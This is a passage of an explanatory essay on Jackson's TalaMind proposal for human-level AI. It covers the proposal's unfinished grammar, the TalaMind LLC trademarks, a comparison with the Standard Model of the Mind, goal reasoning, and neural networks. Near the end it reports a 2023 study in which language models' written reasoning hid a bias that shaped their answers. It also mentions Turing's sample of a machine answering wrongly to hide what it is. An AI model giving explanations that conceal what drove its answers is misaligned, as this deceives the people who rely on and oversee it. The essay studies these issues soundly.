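Jackson does not claim that the thesis achieves human-level AI or identifies every ability it would need. He says the prototype is far from ready for practical use, and that much work remains before a functioning system could program itself or learn in the ways he describes. He also leaves common-sense knowledge, spatial reasoning and visualization, and the organization of a system's general categories to other researchers.

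Tala's grammar is unfinished. Jackson designed a syntax that he thinks could eventually cover all of English, but he expects that completing it would be a large job for several researchers. His 2021 paper on goal reasoning still listed experiments comparing Tala agents with people or other AI systems as future work. He writes that TalaMind needs the involvement of the AI research community to succeed.

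## What has Jackson published and argued since 2014?

After his doctorate, Jackson needed other researchers to take up TalaMind, and he has written much of his work since then to interest them. The design has changed little, but he has compared it with other people's designs and added to his list of what a human-level mind must do. He has also argued for combining a natural language of thought with neural networks, which are systems of simple connected units that learn from examples.

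### TalaMind LLC

Jackson lists his affiliation on his papers as TalaMind LLC, a company in Troy, Michigan. According to *TalaMind LLC*, a page in an online trademark directory, the company has filed for 13 US trademarks and registered three. They include "Tala" and "Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence", the main title of the thesis. The directory's entry for *TALA Trademark* says the company filed for that mark in June 2016 to cover consulting, research, design and development services. The company's filings fall into two classes, one for computer and scientific services and one for advertising and business, and neither covers downloadable software.

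The company's website has a page about the Tala language and a publications page. Jackson (2019) told a correspondent that the thesis and his later papers are available on the publications page. He is the sole author of the 2017 and 2021 papers that carry the company's name, and in neither does he thank a funder or a colleague at the company. The only TalaMind software he describes in them is the thesis prototype. TalaMind LLC therefore looks more like a name for one man's research than a software business, though it may have staff or money that the papers don't mention.

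### Comparing TalaMind with the Standard Model of the Mind

In 2017 Jackson compared TalaMind with the "Standard Model of the Mind", a proposal with much wider support. John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom wanted researchers to agree on a common account of cognitive architecture, the structure of a mind that stays the same whatever the mind knows. They started from a 2013 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and drew on three existing architectures, ACT-R, Sigma and Soar.

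In their model, working memory holds what the mind is thinking about, declarative memory stores facts, and procedural memory stores rules for what to do. The mind runs in cycles, matching its rules against the contents of working memory to choose the next step. Other components handle perception and movement.

Jackson found four features of TalaMind that the model did not clearly include, and he reported Rosenbloom's comments on each from private correspondence. One was artificial consciousness. Jackson thought scientists might not agree that a machine had a human-level mind unless it had some awareness of itself. Rosenbloom replied that the model permits this but included no mechanism for self-reflection because researchers had not agreed on one.

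TalaMind also allows a "society of mind", Minsky's term for a mind made of many smaller agents. The subagents in Jackson's prototype are a simple version of one. In the Standard Model many processes run in parallel, and Rosenbloom said that whether they could form such a society depended on how much parallelism the model's procedural memory allowed. He added that researchers had not agreed that a society of mind was a useful way to build general AI.

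Jackson's next feature was nested conceptual simulation, which Leo and Ben use to imagine each other's choices. Rosenbloom was unsure whether the model needed anything extra for this, since ACT-R, Sigma and Soar might be able to reason about other minds with their existing mechanisms.

These three differences are mild, because Laird and his colleagues were recording what researchers agreed on, and leaving something out didn't mean rejecting it. They disagreed with Jackson more directly about self-programming. In the Standard Model, procedural memory has no direct access to itself, so one procedure can't rewrite another the way executable concepts can in TalaMind. Rosenbloom replied that Soar and ACT-R may have achieved self-programming by reasoning about a description of a procedure in working memory and then creating a new procedure to match.

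With Rosenbloom's method, Ben would change how he makes bread by thinking about a description of the recipe, improving it, and building a new procedure from it. People seem to work more like this than like a TalaMind system. For example, a cyclist can't inspect the skill of balancing, but can take advice about cornering and practice it until it becomes automatic. Since Laird and his colleagues wanted to describe human-like minds, the restriction may count in their favor. But a machine doesn't have to be restricted in this way, and Jackson's method is more direct.

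Jackson also thought the model's account of learning was too narrow. In the model, more complex learning combines a few basic kinds, such as favoring actions that have worked, combining rules and storing new facts. Jackson considered it clear that this set could not support higher-level learning, such as understanding a new subject by analogy with a familiar one. But he did not rule out every combination, and simple operations can add up to very complicated ones, as in any computer program.

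He had better grounds for asking whether the model had anything like TalaMind's archetype level. In the model, declarative memory is a network of symbolic relations. Such a network can easily record that a cracker is a kind of bread, but it needs something more to represent how much a cracker differs from a typical loaf.

### Human-like, not human-identical

In March 2018 the AAAI held a symposium at Stanford on ethics, safety and trustworthiness in intelligent agents. dblp's *AAAI Spring Symposia 2018* lists a paper by Jackson, "Toward Beneficial Human-Level AI... and Beyond". He later cited it for a distinction between human-identical and human-like AI. A human-identical system is indistinguishable from a person, which is the criterion in the Turing test. A human-like system has comparable abilities and people can understand it, but it doesn't have to pass for human. Jackson thinks human-like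 systems may be enough, and that aiming for them may even be important for making AI beneficial.

In one of the sample exchanges in Turing's 1950 paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. Answering like this helps a machine pass the test, because a quick, correct answer would reveal that it is a machine. But someone who relies on a machine for arithmetic wants the right answer, and someone who relies on it for advice doesn't want it to be practiced at hiding what it is.

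A machine that resembles people can still be unsafe, as Jackson knew in 1974, when he worried more about a human dictator than about machines. So most of the benefit has to come from people being able to understand the system, and from the system's values. *Toward Human-Level Goal Reasoning with a Natural Language of Thought* describes beneficial AI as good for humanity and for life in general. Jackson says there that a human-level AI would have to understand and share human values. He says it would also need some understanding of emotions, because they affect which goals people choose and how they rank them.

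Jackson is right to ask that a system both understand human values and share them. A con artist may understand what a victim wants without caring about the victim. But in the 2021 paper he leaves the method for achieving this to other researchers' work on emotion and machine ethics. A system that represents "Ben should not harm Leo" in Tala still needs some reason to act on that sentence when it conflicts with another goal. It also needs a way to choose which values to share when people disagree, or when what is good for people is bad for other living things.

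### The two 2019 books

Dover published Jackson's thesis as a paperback on 1 September 2019. The publisher's description includes the question of whether human-level AI is necessary for humanity's survival, a much larger claim for the subject than Jackson made in 1974.

A third edition of the textbook came out the same year. Jackson added a discussion of AI in the 21st century, including deep neural networks, which have many layers of units. He also acknowledged that other researchers had not generally accepted the TalaMind approach.

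In 2021 he suggested this was because AI scientists had for decades assumed that computers should represent thoughts in formal logic or simpler symbolic languages. They had not, he wrote, reached that view by analyzing the alternative and agreeing that it couldn't work. He may well be right, but researchers also had a practical reason to wait. Tala still needed a great deal of work, and few people had much reason to start on it without a system that did something new. By 2019 a large part of the field had also turned from logic to neural networks, so Jackson's best arguments, which were against logic, were relevant to fewer of the people he needed to persuade.

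### Goals as sentences

In his 2021 paper, Jackson tries to apply TalaMind to goal reasoning, an agent's ability to form goals, choose among them and give them up when necessary. He defines a human-level goal as the grammatical object of a sentence of the form "X wants Y". Y can be almost anything English allows, including another person's goal, as in "A wants B to want C". It can also be unrealistic, as when someone wants to have his cake and eat it too.

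The definition covers every goal that people can describe, but grammar often lets them leave part of a goal unstated. In "Leo wants bread", the object of "wants" is "bread", with no mention of what Leo wants to do with it. Normally he would be satisfied once he had some to eat, but a photographer who wants bread for a picture only needs to borrow a loaf. A system has to fill in the missing part before it can tell whether anyone has achieved the goal.

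Jackson then defines human-level goal reasoning as all the forms of goal reasoning that the higher-level mentalities use. To the five main groups of these in the thesis, the 2021 list adds another five, for a total of ten:

- sociality, emotions and values
- visualization and reasoning about space and time
- curiosity, self-programming and theory of mind
- creativity and originality
- generality, effectiveness and efficiency

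Some of the additions were already part of the thesis. For example, its prototype was supposed to illustrate self-programming and theory of mind. Visualization is a bigger change, because Jackson had earlier left it to other researchers.

He explains how reasoning about goals would help with most of these abilities. An agent that can invent goals and decide whether to pursue them can be more original, and one that asks "Why should I think about this?" can control its own thinking. These connections are sensible, but he defines human-level goal reasoning as whatever the mentalities use, so the claim that they need it is partly true by definition.

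The way he picks the mentalities raises a similar difficulty. He proposes to define human-level intelligence by finding abilities that people have and no AI system has yet achieved. Taken literally, the definition would shrink whenever AI improved. It works better if researchers fix the list and then ask how much of it a system can do. Jackson seems to use it this way when he says that no single system had yet combined all ten robustly at a human level.

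Jackson mainly argues that a system thinking in English could represent any thought about goals that people can put into words. One of his examples is "Goal A conflicts with goal B, and supports goal C." But representing a conflict is much easier than noticing one. If Ben wants to give Leo all his grain today and bake with it tomorrow, then to notice the conflict he needs to know that he can't bake with grain he has given away, which isn't part of either goal.

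The prototype also had simpler gaps. It did not recognize when achieving one goal also satisfied another, and it did not drop goals that an agent no longer needed. If Ben wanted grain only to make bread, and Leo gave him a loaf, Ben would still want the grain. Jackson left these functions out because other researchers had already studied them. That is reasonable for a prototype, but it means this one handled only a small part of goal reasoning.

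### Neural networks and the black box

Jackson considers three ways to reach human-level AI: using only symbols, using only neural networks, or combining the two. He thinks symbols alone could work in theory, though relying only on formal logic would be a great handicap. He prefers the combination, in which networks would recognize patterns that are hard to define in words and symbolic structures would support reasoning with sentences. TalaMind always had room for networks at its associative level, and he says they could also help at the other two levels. He left integrating them to future research.

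Jackson saw no reason in principle why neural networks alone could not reach human-level AI, but he gave several reasons for not depending on them. The human brain has about 90 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and he doubted that computers could adequately simulate real neurons on that scale, perhaps even by the end of this century. Children also learn differently from conventional networks, by talking and interacting with other people. Finally, nobody might be able to explain how an immense network worked.

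The objection about simulating the brain has mattered least. The networks behind large language models don't closely imitate real neurons, yet by 2026 these models could converse on almost any subject, write and correct programs, and carry out long tasks from a one-sentence goal. They had also learned abilities that people might expect a designer to build in. *How important is language for human-like intelligence* (Lupyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of systematicity, the ability of anyone who understands "Mary loves John" to understand "John loves Mary" too. This is easy in Tala because the system can swap the subject and object. An untrained network is hardly systematic at all, but Lupyan and colleagues explain that systematicity emerges when the network learns from language. So does pragmatic inference, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

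This weakens Jackson's case for having the symbolic part of a system handle sentences and the network handle other patterns. It also partly supports his older belief that natural language is central to human-level AI, although the models learned from English text without needing a designer to build an English-like language of thought.

His point about the black box has held up better, since researchers still can't fully explain how a large network reaches its answers. Many language models now write out reasoning in English before they answer, which looks a little like thinking in Tala. But the written reasoning may not show what led to the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern.

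An inspector of a TalaMind system could read the same sentences that the system reasons with, but this advantage applies only to the linguistic level. If a network supplies the claim that the grain is poisonous, the inspector can follow everything Ben concludes from it and still not know why the network produced it. The more work Jackson gives to networks, the less of the system's behavior an inspector can explain by reading its sentences. A large system might also produce more Tala than anyone could read. Jackson had the same worry in 1974 about machines that print out their reasoning.

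The paper came out in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It gives Jackson's view of neural networks at that time and does not assess the language models that followed.

### Responses to TalaMind

Rosenbloom answered Jackson's questions about the Standard Model, and Laird asked Jackson to explain how it related to TalaMind's three levels. Sravya Kondrakunta invited him to write the goal-reasoning paper, and two anonymous reviewers commented on it. The unsigned blog post *AI and Society* lists him among the contributors to the 2018 symposium volume but does not assess his paper.

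Jackson's work also drew some friendly interest on the Ontolog forum, an online discussion group. Di Maio (2019) shared his publications there and hoped they might help people move beyond AI research that she found too narrow, adding that there was a lot to read. Another member, Alex Shkotin, thought a sample Tala sentence looked like the output of Link Grammar, which describes a sentence as labeled links between pairs of words. Jackson first replied that future researchers could explore such grammars. About twenty minutes later, after reading more, he wrote that Tala's design might already be equivalent or similar to one.

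If so, researchers could perhaps adapt existing Link Grammar software to produce Tala from ordinary English, which would save some of the work on Tala's unfinished grammar. But these exchanges were about how TalaMind relates to other work, and none of them tested whether it could do what Jackson hoped.

The trademark record gives a small hint of activity after the 2021 paper. TalaMind LLC registered "Tala" in January 2017, and the directory lists the mark as live. American law requires an owner to file a declaration between the fifth and sixth years after registration, or within a six-month grace period, normally stating that the mark is still in use. If the directory is up to date, the company probably filed in 2022 or 2023.
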